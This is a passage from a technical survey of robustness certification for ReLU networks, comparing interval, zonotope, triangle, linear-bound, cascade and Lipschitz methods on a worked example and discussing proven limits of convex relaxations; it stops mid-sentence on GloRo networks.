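A zonotope tracks shared inputs by representing every neuron as a linear expression in a common list of symbols e1, e2 and so on, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. In the small network, x = ε·e1, so the expression for any neuron that depends on x also contains e1. When two such neurons are added later, their e1 terms can cancel. Linear steps only multiply and add the coefficients, so they lose no precision.

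Stable ReLUs lose nothing either, because they return their sum unchanged or return zero. For an unstable neuron, whose sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the zonotope encloses the bent ReLU curve in a band between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl, with λ = u/(u − l).

A new symbol then stands for the neuron's unknown position within the band, so each unstable neuron adds one symbol to the list (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) starts with a flat box and tilts it to reduce its area. The slope λ can't exceed u/(u − l), because the band would no longer cover the ReLU. For a sum between −1 and 1, tilting the box to this slope reduces its area from 2 to 1.

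At ε = 1.25, λ is 0.5 for h1 and 0.3 for h2, which gives

- h1 = 0.5x + 0.3125 + 0.3125·e2
- h2 = 0.6x + 0.225 + 0.525·e3
- m = 1 + h1 − h2 = 1.0875 − 0.1x + 0.3125·e2 − 0.525·e3

Most of the dependence on x has cancelled. The smallest value of m is 0.125, at x = 1.25, e2 = −1 and e3 = 1, so the zonotope certifies an input that interval bounds cannot. For budgets ε between 1 and 2, the zonotope's lower bound on m is 2 − 1.5ε, which is positive when ε is below 4/3.

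The zonotope also loses precision because its band for h1 extends down to −0.625, although a ReLU output is never negative. At small budgets this loss outweighs the gain from cancellation. At ε = 0.5, the zonotope bound is 0.75, while intervals give the exact value of 1. Both bounds are sound, so a certifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

It also has to pass a table of coefficients through each layer instead of two lists. For a network with l layers of w neurons, Li and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of lw³ operations, compared with lw² for intervals. With 1,024 neurons per layer, that is roughly a thousand times more computation.

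### The triangle

The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU curve between l and u is a triangle, given by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints are the two halves of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line that joins its ends. The exact mixed-integer description given earlier gives the same triangle if the solver may set the on/off variable a to a fraction. For h1 at input 0, the interval box has area 2ε², the zonotope's band ε² and the triangle ε²/2.

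With a triangle for each unstable neuron, the certifier can minimise the margin by linear programming. In the small network, h1 should be as small as possible and h2 as large as possible. That puts h1 on its two lower edges and h2 on its upper edge, so that for any x the smallest margin is

1 + max(0, x) − (2ε − 1)(x + ε)/(2ε).

This expression falls until x = 0 and then rises, so its minimum is 1.5 − ε. The triangle therefore certifies budgets below 1.5. At ε = 1.25 its bound is 0.25, compared with −0.5 from intervals. At ε = 1.75 its bound is −0.25, although the true smallest margin is 0.25, so the certifier refuses a robust input.

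Certification fails at 1.75 because the relaxation again allows an impossible combination. At x = 0 it allows h1 = 0 together with h2 = 1.25, which makes the margin −0.25. In the real network, h2 is 0 at that point and the margin is 1. The relaxed values satisfy each neuron's own three constraints, with h2 half on (a = 0.5) in the solver's terms. The real network never combines h1 = 0 with a positive h2, because h1 = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and a positive h2 requires x > 0.5. A relaxation that treats one neuron at a time cannot exclude this combination. Methods that relax several neurons together can exclude some of these combinations, but they require more computation. In this network, the smallest convex set containing every true triple (x, h1, h2) would give the exact bound.

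Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but a certifier has to solve many of them, because every triangle requires values of l and u, and the tightest version of the method solves separate programs to find them. Li and colleagues report that this takes from several hours to several days for a single input to a typical CIFAR-10 network, and that the largest budget the method can certify is still usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the largest a complete verifier can.

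### Linear bounds with fixed slopes

CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues) avoid solving the linear program. They keep the triangle's upper edge but replace its two lower edges with a single line, h ≥ αz, with slope α between 0 and 1. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU, so any slope in this range gives a sound bound.

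Using only one lower line per unstable neuron loses precision, but Singh and colleagues do so to keep the number of bounds from growing exponentially. Suppose a neuron adds up p unstable neurons from the layer below. With one lower line each, the sum has a single lower bound, but with two it has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, one for every way of choosing between the lines, and the next layer multiplies the choices again.

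The method then works backwards from the margin to the input. It replaces each hidden neuron in the expression for the margin with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, since a smaller value then lowers the margin, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This leaves an expression in that layer's sums, which are linear in the previous layer's neurons. The method repeats the replacement until only input coordinates remain.

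In the small network at ε = 1.25, h1 has coefficient +1, so αx takes its place. The coefficient of h2 is −1, so its upper line, 0.6x + 0.75, takes its place. The result is

m ≥ 1 + αx − 0.6x − 0.75 = 0.25 + (α − 0.6)x.

The smallest value of a linear expression over a ball of radius ε can be computed directly. It is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients for the l-infinity norm, or minus ε times the length of the coefficient vector for the l2 norm. Here the smallest value is 0.25 − 1.25·|α − 0.6|.

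The bound now depends on α. For each neuron separately, both papers choose whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. This gives slope 1 to a neuron whose range is mostly positive and slope 0 to one whose range is mostly negative. At input 0, h1 ranges from −ε to ε, so the two slopes leave equal areas. CROWN then chooses 1 and DeepPoly chooses 0. At ε = 1.25, CROWN's bound is −0.25 and DeepPoly's is −0.5, and neither method certifies the input for any budget above 1.

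So at ε = 1.25 both rules do worse than the zonotope, which certifies the input. Fast-Lin, one of the two fast certifiers of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For h1 that slope is 0.5, and the bound is 0.125, the same as the zonotope's. The area of h1's region cannot help choose the slope here, because it equals ε² for every slope between 0 and 1. The bound depends on how the errors in h1 and h2 combine, which a rule applied to one neuron at a time cannot take into account.

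The area rule helps on average. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest l-infinity budget that CROWN and Fast-Lin could each certify on 100 test images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 1.5 s → 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 9.0 s → 16.7 s |

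CROWN could certify only tiny perturbation budgets. The smallest budget usually used on MNIST is 0.1, ten times what CROWN could certify on this network. The smallest usually used on CIFAR-10 is 2/255, or about 0.0078, nearly five times what CROWN could certify there.

Part of the shortfall comes from depth. The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, which the method computes by treating that neuron as the output and working back to the input. Errors in early layers widen the gap between l and u in later ones, which makes more neurons unstable and their triangles larger. Li and colleagues conclude that linear relaxations cannot certify anything useful for networks of more than about ten layers.

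A certifier can limit this growth by working each bound back to the input. In the example network of Singh and colleagues, one second-layer neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2. Adding the highest values of the two ReLUs gives 4, while replacing each ReLU with its upper line and bounding the resulting expression over the inputs gives 3. However, every neuron needs its own backward pass through all earlier layers. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the total computation is on the order of m²n³.

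### Linear bounds with optimised slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly each compute one bound, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that extra running time cannot improve it. Xu and colleagues' method, now called α-CROWN, uses extra time to raise the bound. It adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. The bound stays sound because each slope can be anything between 0 and 1.

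At ε = 1.25 the bound is 0.25 − 1.25·|α − 0.6|. Lowering the slope α from 1 to 0.8 raises the bound from −0.25 to 0, and lowering it further to 0.6 raises the bound to 0.25, because the two x terms then cancel. In general, the best slope for h1 is 1 − 1/(2ε), which gives a bound of 1.5 − ε, the same as the triangle relaxation's.

Xu and colleagues point out that linear bounds with the best slopes match the optimum of the triangle's linear program whenever both methods use the same l and u for every neuron. Slope optimisation can stop at any moment, for example as soon as the bound turns positive, because every slope along the way gives a valid bound.

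In deeper networks, optimised slopes can even give tighter bounds than the linear program. The linear program uses fixed values of l and u, which determine the size of each triangle. Gradient ascent can adjust the slopes in the early layers to tighten l and u in the later ones, which makes the triangles smaller. This does not help in the small network, because its hidden units receive the input directly and their ranges are already exact.

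The table collects the bounds at input 0 for budgets between 1 and 2.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies below | At ε = 1.25 | At ε = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 − 2ε | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear, slope 0 for h1 | 2 − 2ε | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear, slope 1 for h1 | 1 − ε | 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Zonotope | 2 − 1.5ε | 4/3 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Triangle, or linear with best slope | 1.5 − ε | 3/2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
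| Exact minimum | 2 − ε | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

### What one split recovers

Of the methods in the table, only the exact one certifies the input at ε = 1.75. Splitting the ball at x = 0 removes the impossible combination that prevented the triangle relaxation from certifying it.

- For x between −1.75 and 0, h1 is off. The sum entering h2 is at most −1, so h2 is off too, and the margin is exactly 1.
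- For x between 0 and 1.75, h1 is on and equals x. The sum entering h2 runs from −1 to 2.5, so h2 is still unstable, and its upper line is now 10x/7. The margin is at least 1 + x − 10x/7 = 1 − 3x/7, which is smallest at x = 1.75, where it equals 0.25.

The lower of the two results, 0.25, is the exact minimum. The same split gives 2 − ε for every budget between 1 and 2, even though h2 remains unstable in the right half. The upper line for h2 there starts at 0 when x = 0, instead of at 1.25, so h2 can no longer be large where h1 is small.

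Intervals gain much less from the split. In the right half, the interval bound still combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 2.5, so it stays at −1.5. A certifier using intervals that kept halving the undecided pieces would need four splits, giving five pieces, to prove the input robust. Looser bounds leave more pieces to examine, which is why complete verifiers put effort into making bounds tight as well as fast.

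Cutting the input range is easy with one input, but an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and Xu and colleagues describe input splitting as ineffective at the scale of CIFAR-10. For images, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off. In the small network, "h1 is off" means x ≤ 0, but plain linear bounds still let x range over the whole ball. With h1 set to 0 and x allowed to reach 1.75, the bound for that half is −1.5, which is worse than the −0.25 that the best slope gave without splitting. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete because it cannot recognise a case that no input satisfies. Their verifier therefore solves a linear program when nothing else will settle a case, and it was still about 30 times faster than one that used linear programs throughout.

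*Beta-CROWN* instead builds the condition into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the half where x ≤ 0, the term −βx is never negative, so 2x − 1 ≤ 2x − 1 − βx. With β = 2, the right side is −1 for every x, which proves that h2 is off in that half. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the verifier then doesn't need to solve a linear program for each case, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the combined tool α,β-CROWN, gives the number as tens of thousands.

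### Cheap certifiers first

For budgets below 1, intervals are enough to certify input 0, and slower methods waste time. Between 1 and 1.5 the certifier needs tighter bounds, and it needs a split only above 1.5. This suggests running the methods from fastest to slowest and stopping at the first certificate. α,β-CROWN does this within one tool, trying optimised linear bounds first and starting branch and bound only if they fail.

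*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to separate incomplete certifiers. Its cascade first runs a fast certifier based on linear programming (LP), which does not solve the program exactly. Any input this certifier refuses goes to a second one based on semidefinite programming (SDP), the method of *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The SDP certifier starts from an exact description of each ReLU with input z and output h: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. It then treats the products of neuron values as entries in one large table and requires only that the table be positive semidefinite. Every genuine table of products meets this condition, but so do some impossible ones. The products constrain neurons jointly, which separate triangles do not.

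A cascade certifies every input that at least one of its certifiers certifies, and since each certificate is a proof in its own right, the whole remains sound. If the first certifier takes time T₁ per input and certifies a share p of the inputs, and the second takes T₂, the average time per input is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

The first stage saves time only if T₁ is less than pT₂.

Maleki and colleagues tested the cascade on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each. One had been trained with an SDP-based method and the other with an LP-based one. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, they report:

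| Certifier | SDP-trained: certified | Time per image | LP-trained: certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP alone | 42% | not reported | 82% | not reported |
| SDP alone | 88% | 329 min | 88% | 329 min |
| LP, then SDP | 88% | 191 min | 88% | 59 min |
| LP, then SDP in steps | 88% | 134 min | 88% | 42 min |
| Same, without the last step | 88% | 111 min | 88% | 35 min |

On both networks the cascade certified as many images as SDP alone, in 58% of the time on the first and 18% on the second. On the first network it certified 88% of the images and an attack changed the label of 10%, so between 88% and 90% are robust. On the second network the attack succeeded on 12% and the cascade certified the other 88%.

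The cascade times in the table's third row appear to be calculated rather than measured, since each equals the share of images that LP refused multiplied by the average SDP time (for example, 0.58 × 329 = 191). If the images that LP refuses also take SDP longer than average, the real saving is smaller. The paper also lists identical SDP results and times for the two networks at all four budgets it tests, which would be a surprising coincidence for networks trained in different ways. All the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests a test set of about 50 images.

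The rows marked "in steps" apply the same idea within the SDP certifier. Maleki and colleagues first run a version with few constraints, then add constraints for the images still uncertified. On the SDP-trained network, the loosest version took 104 minutes per image and certified 42%, the middle version took 152 minutes and certified 88%, and the full version took 329 minutes and also certified 88%. Running all three in turn took 231 minutes per image, and stopping after the second took 192. Both are slower than running the middle version on every image. The loosest version fails the test above because it takes 104 minutes per image and saves only 42% of the middle version's 152 minutes, or 64. At a budget of 0.25, the loosest version certified nothing, and the stepwise procedure took 206 minutes, compared with 156 for the full version alone.

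A cascade can also certify more images than its best member. At a budget of 0.25, on the SDP-trained network, LP certified 14% of the images, SDP 22% and the cascade 36%. The cascade's total is the sum of the other two, so LP and SDP certified no image in common. Maleki and colleagues say such gains arise because the SDP solver often fails to converge. The attack succeeded on 58% of the images at this budget, so at most 42% are robust, compared with the 36% that the cascade certified.

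These experiments show how the savings arise, but their baseline is very slow, at five and a half hours per image. Li and colleagues advise against SDP certifiers for now, because complete verifiers and linear bounds can finish in minutes on networks that take SDP hours. Maleki and colleagues left the leading verifiers out of their comparison, reasoning that including them would mainly confirm the cascade's guarantee. An operator with a network this small would probably do better to run α,β-CROWN from the start.

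Reordering a cascade of sound certifiers saves no time on inputs that are not robust, because no stage can certify them and so every stage has to run. Running an attack first can remove many of these inputs with little computation.

### Reusing earlier proofs

Certifiers can also save computation by reusing work across related cases. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers that can change a few pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attacker who changes two of them has 306,936 pairs to choose from, and a certifier has many similar cases to check for one image.

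Proof sharing relies on templates. A template is a box of neuron values at a middle layer, where the certifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right label for every point in the box. If the intervals for a new question fit inside the box, the certifier can stop at that layer. In the small network, "h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at most 0.9" is a template for class A, because the margin is then at least 0.1. For input 0.5 and ε = 0.4, h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and h2 between 0 and 0.8, so both ranges fit the template and the input is robust.

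If a share ρ of the questions fits a template at layer k of a network with L layers, certification saves ρ(L − k)/L of the original work, minus the work of building and checking templates. If the network has seven layers and 80% of questions fit a template at layer 2, certification would run at most 2.3 times as fast.

Gains in practice are smaller because the questions differ too much. Input 1.5 with ε = 0.1 is also robust, and intervals prove it, since h1 is at least 1.4 and h2 is at most 2.2. But a single box that covers both this question and the previous one must allow h1 = 0.1 together with h2 = 2.2, where the margin is −1.1. Das and colleagues trace the problem to unstable neurons. A template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any question the template covers, and each unstable neuron loosens the bound. When different questions make different neurons unstable, a template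 that covers enough questions to be useful has bounds too loose to prove anything.

The tool FastCert first samples a few verification questions and estimates how many would fit a template. It then chooses which layers get templates, or uses none if they are unlikely to save time. Across a large set of tasks, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing template method.

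## Proven limits of interval and convex relaxations

Some false refusals come from shortcuts inside the certifier. At input 0 of the small network, tuning the slope of the linear bounds raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, but further tuning cannot reach the true limit of 2. Several theorems distinguish refusals that better engineering can remove from those that are unavoidable with a given type of relaxation. Some of these theorems seem to contradict each other, but the difference is whether each one fixes the network before or after the budget.

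### The best bound from separate neurons

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that replace each activation function separately with a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest such region for a ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a higher lower bound than the triangle's linear program if both use the same range l to u for every neuron. This limit, the convex relaxation barrier, holds for every network and every convex input region. Intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly cannot exceed it. α-CROWN can give a higher bound than a linear program whose l and u are loose, but not than one that computes every l and u as tightly as triangles allow.

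Salman and colleagues proved that dual methods cannot get past the barrier, because their best bound equals the triangle's even when they keep the exact ReLU. A dual method drops the equations that link one layer to the next, adds their violations to the margin, each weighted by a multiplier, and adjusts the multipliers to raise the minimum. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into one small minimisation per neuron, of an expression linear in the neuron's input and output. Such an expression has the same minimum over the ReLU curve as over the triangle around it. In the small network at ε = 1.75, the best multipliers give −0.25, exactly the triangle's bound.

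The theorem does not give the size of the gap, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes to solve linear programs to optimality, first for every neuron's bounds l and u and then for the margin. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives bounds on the worst-case error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack gives the lower bound, and the two relaxations give upper bounds. The exact solver had an hour per image, so its result is a range where it timed out on some images.

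| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best separate relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For certification | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved at least 65.6% of the test images correctly labelled and robust, while the fast bounds certified 28.7%. The fast bounds therefore falsely refused at least 36.9% of the images. The best separate relaxation certifies just under 10 percentage points more, so better engineering within this type of relaxation can remove at most about a quarter of the false refusals. On the network in the last row, the fast bounds falsely refused only 7% of the images,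 and the best relaxation recovered nearly all of them. But that network is a poor one to copy because it mislabels 39% of unaltered images.

Salman and colleagues also compared the largest perturbation each method could certify with the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack could find. The certified perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times smaller for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller for CIFAR-10 networks. An attack can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap. The calculation was so slow that they used only ten images from each dataset. These results don't establish how large the gap is in a network with millions of neurons, where the same method would need millions of linear programs.

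The barrier does not cover semidefinite relaxations, branch and bound, or certificates based on Lipschitz constants. It also does not cover every method that relaxes one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents such a method, which relates each ReLU's output to the separate inputs that feed it, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum. The paper's fast algorithm certified more inputs than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

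An example from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows why the separate inputs help. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, so its output never exceeds 1. The triangle bounds the ReLU by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which allows an output of 1.5 when both inputs are 1. But both inputs are at most 1, so the ReLU is also at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives the exact limit of 1. The triangle cannot express this constraint because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, while the constraint uses x₂ on its own. In the small network every hidden unit has just one input, so using the inputs separately does not tighten the bounds there.

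### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

The barrier applies to a given network, so a different network for the same task might avoid the refusals. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit on interval analysis that holds for every ReLU network.

Their dataset has three points on a line: −2 and 2 with a negative label and 0 with a positive one. The network outputs one number, whose sign is the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the most one can ask for is robustness at every budget below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this, and a network can compute it as

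1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At input 0, interval propagation treats the ReLUs as if they could all reach ε at once, although at least one of them is always zero. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2ε, so certification fails from ε = 0.5 onwards. Mirman and colleagues illustrate the problem with another robust network and the input ranges −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. Interval propagation gives the output range −1 to 1 for all three, so it cannot determine the sign of the output for any of them.

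A better choice of weights helps a good deal. The network

1 − ReLU(5x − 4) − ReLU(−5x − 4)

stays at 1 between −0.8 and 0.8 and still crosses zero at −1 and 1. Intervals certify input 0 for budgets below 0.9. Replacing 5 and 4 with 50 and 49 raises the limit to 0.99, and larger weights bring it as close to 1 as one likes. In both networks, intervals also certify −2 and 2 at every budget below 1.

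Mirman and colleagues proved that for every ReLU network, whatever its depth or width, there is some budget below 1 at which an interval certifier refuses at least one of the three points. A network certified at every budget below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output is zero at both −1 and 1. By working through the operations that make up a network, they show that if a network gives two points the same output, its interval bound over some range strictly between those points includes that output. The interval bound over some range strictly inside −1 to 1 therefore includes zero, so the certifier must refuse at some budget below 1.

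A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer, and it applies to small budgets as well. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any budget α up to 1, no such network, however wide, can have interval certificates at all the points once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At α = 0.1, a twentieth of the spacing, 25 points are enough to make this impossible.

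### Networks built for intervals

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, some deeper ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. The same network works for every box, but a smaller δ may require a different one.

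This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Let f be 1 − |x| and δ be 0.1. Around input 0, the true minimum of f for budget ε is 1 − ε, so the network's interval lower bound is at least 0.9 − ε and intervals certify every budget below 0.9. For any chosen budget below 1, a small enough δ gives a network that intervals can certify. The impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works for all of these budgets. Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then let the budget approach 1, where the true minimum eventually falls below any fixed δ.

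Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between a certified accuracy of about 60% and an ordinary accuracy above 95%. A reader might object that the result probably doesn't explain much of this gap, and the order of the quantifiers supports that objection.

If images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart for a fixed perturbation budget ε, the positive theorem guarantees that there is a network that labels the images correctly and that interval analysis can certify. The gap must then come mostly from the difficulty of finding such a network, or from its size.

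The same function can also be easy or hard for intervals depending on how the weights implement it. The margin of the small network equals

m = 1 + ReLU(h1 − h2) − ReLU(x − 1)

for every x. At input 0 and a budget between 1 and 2, the middle term is at least 0 and the last ReLU is at most ε − 1. Intervals therefore give m ≥ 2 − ε, which is the exact minimum, and the limit for certification rises from 1 to the true distance of 2. At input 3 the rewriting raises it from 1/3 to 3/4, still short of the true distance of 1. Baader and colleagues give a similar pair of networks for a function with values between 0 and 1. Intervals give the range 0 to 1.5 for one network and 0 to 1 for the other.

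The general construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it adds up small bumps placed on a grid over the input space, then clips the sum so that the slice's interval cannot exceed its height. On a given box, slices well below the minimum of f or well above its maximum are exact, and the excess error comes from a few slices near the minimum and maximum. The grid must be fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring grid points. For an MNIST image, splitting the range of each of the 784 pixels in half already gives about 10²³⁶ cells, far too many to build the network this way.

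Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the smooth S-shaped sigmoid and tanh. They also asked whether a more efficient construction exists. Such a construction would make it possible to approximate any network's output range by converting the network into a version suited to intervals and running a single interval pass. But they proved that, for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, approximating this range to within any δ below 1/2 is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard conjecture, while at δ = 1/2 the problem is trivial. So even someone who already has a robust network faces a hard problem in building an equivalent one that intervals can certify. This is again a worst-case result, and training may still find suitable networks for particular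 datasets.

### Relaxing whole layers together

In the small network, relaxing both hidden units together gives the exact bound because the margin is a linear function of a single hidden layer. Mao and colleagues proved that this exactness does not extend to deeper networks, even if the certifier computes the smallest convex region for each layer.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

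u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive, and the true minimum of the output is 1. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude the midpoint, since each of them relates only neighbouring layers. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, it would be at least 0.5 everywhere, and the relaxation would still give −0.5 or less and refuse.

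Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. The general theorem is that for every convex input region with flat faces and every error T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the relaxation's bound. A relaxation can also span several layers, and one that spans all of them is exact. Mao and colleagues proved that spanning any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, even 99%, does not guarantee exactness. Their proof takes a network like the one above and adds layers between its two halves that pass values on unchanged, until no constraint spans both halves. They extended the results to sigmoid and tanh networks.

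These theorems show that there are networks on which the relaxations lose a lot of precision, but not how common such networks are. Trained networks do not contain long runs of idle layers, so a relaxation that spans a few layers may lose much less precision on them than the theorem permits.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also proved that for every ReLU network f and every input region X of the same kind, there is a network g that equals f on X and for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum. g has polynomially many extra neurons, which carry the input through the hidden layers so that enough information about it reaches the last layer.

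In the theorem, g can depend on X, and for a single fixed region a much simpler change to f is enough to make the lower bound exact. In the example above, the true minimum is 1, so 1 + ReLU(f − 1) equals f on the whole square, and even interval analysis gives it a lower bound of 1. Writing down this network requires knowing the minimum, which the certifier is meant to find.

The network that computes the larger of two inputs is more convincing evidence because it needs no such knowledge. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has exact bounds on every box under constraints that use x₁ and x₂ separately, and nesting it extends this result to any number of inputs. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. That can only be true if the bounds must be exact on every box, since clipping would make them exact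 on any single box.

Mao and colleagues warn that computing the relaxation for the rewritten network may still be intractable. Verification is NP-complete, so if rewriting the network takes polynomial time, computing exact bounds afterwards cannot always take polynomial time unless P = NP.

Mao and colleagues suggest using joint relaxations inside branch and bound instead. With the best layer-by-layer relaxation, this never needs more cases than there are on/off patterns that inputs in the region can produce. They also claim that relaxing neurons separately always takes at least that many cases, which appears too strong. At ε = 1.75 the small network has three possible patterns, yet the triangle relaxation gave the exact minimum after one split, which makes only two cases. The joint relaxation needs no split there, but its bounds take much longer to compute on larger networks. The paper leaves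 practical algorithms to future work.

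## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

The certifiers described so far analyse the ball around each input afresh. A Lipschitz certificate relies instead on one number for the whole network, computed once and reused for every input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance between two inputs. If the margin m has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, then for any two inputs

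|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖.

Every point in the ε-ball is within ε of x, so the margin can fall by at most Kε. If m(x) exceeds Kε, the margin stays positive throughout the ball and the input is locally robust. Equivalently, the label cannot change within a radius of m(x)/K. Overestimating K keeps the certificate sound but shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. With more than two classes, the certifier applies the rule separately to the margin between the predicted class and each other class.

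At run time, the check adds only a subtraction and a comparison for each rival, because the network already computes the scores to make a prediction. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the guarantee that requires the least computation of any currently known.

### Where the radius goes

The usual way to bound K is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the l2 norm, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

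In the small network, the first layer multiplies the input by 1 and by 2, so its norm is √(1² + 2²) = √5. The margin adds h1 and subtracts h2, so its norm is √2. The product of the two norms is √10. At input 0 the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

The margin's slope is 0, 1 or −1 on its three stretches, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, which would give a radius of 1. The product is too large because it combines the worst cases of both layers, which do not occur together in this network. The second layer magnifies a change most when one hidden unit rises and the other falls by the same amount. But neither unit falls as x grows, and where both are on, their changes of 1 and 2 partly cancel.

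A loose K can make a certifier refuse every robust input. On the earlier test set of −1, 0.5, 1.8 and 3, the margins are 1, 1.5, 0.2 and 1. At ε = 0.5 with K = 1, the certifier accepts the three robust inputs and refuses 1.8, as a perfect certifier would. With K = √10, it requires a margin above 1.58, so it refuses all four.

Even the true Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 1 at input 0, half the true radius of 2. One constant for the whole line does not indicate where the margin rises, so the certificate must allow for a margin that falls immediately with slope 1, although the actual margin rises until x = 0.5. A local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope inside the ball, sometimes certifies a larger radius. At input −3 the margin is flat as far as 0, so the local constant certifies a radius of 3, compared with 1 for the global constant and a true radius of 5. At input 0 it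 does not help, because the upward slope just to the right counts as much as a downward one. The certifier would also have to compute a local constant for every new input, which loses most of the speed advantage of a global constant.

Lipschitz certificates are mainly useful for networks designed for them, because ordinary training produces networks with very large Lipschitz constants. Brau and colleagues show that the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, is 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image but reaches zero about 0.07 away. Any valid K for that margin is therefore at least 146. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) also reports that networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation are harder for this kind of certifier, although its own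 verifier, with branch and bound, still certified 61.5% of the images on one such CIFAR-10 network.

### GloRo networks

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network itself. Their GloRo networks (short for "globally robust") have an extra output class, ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

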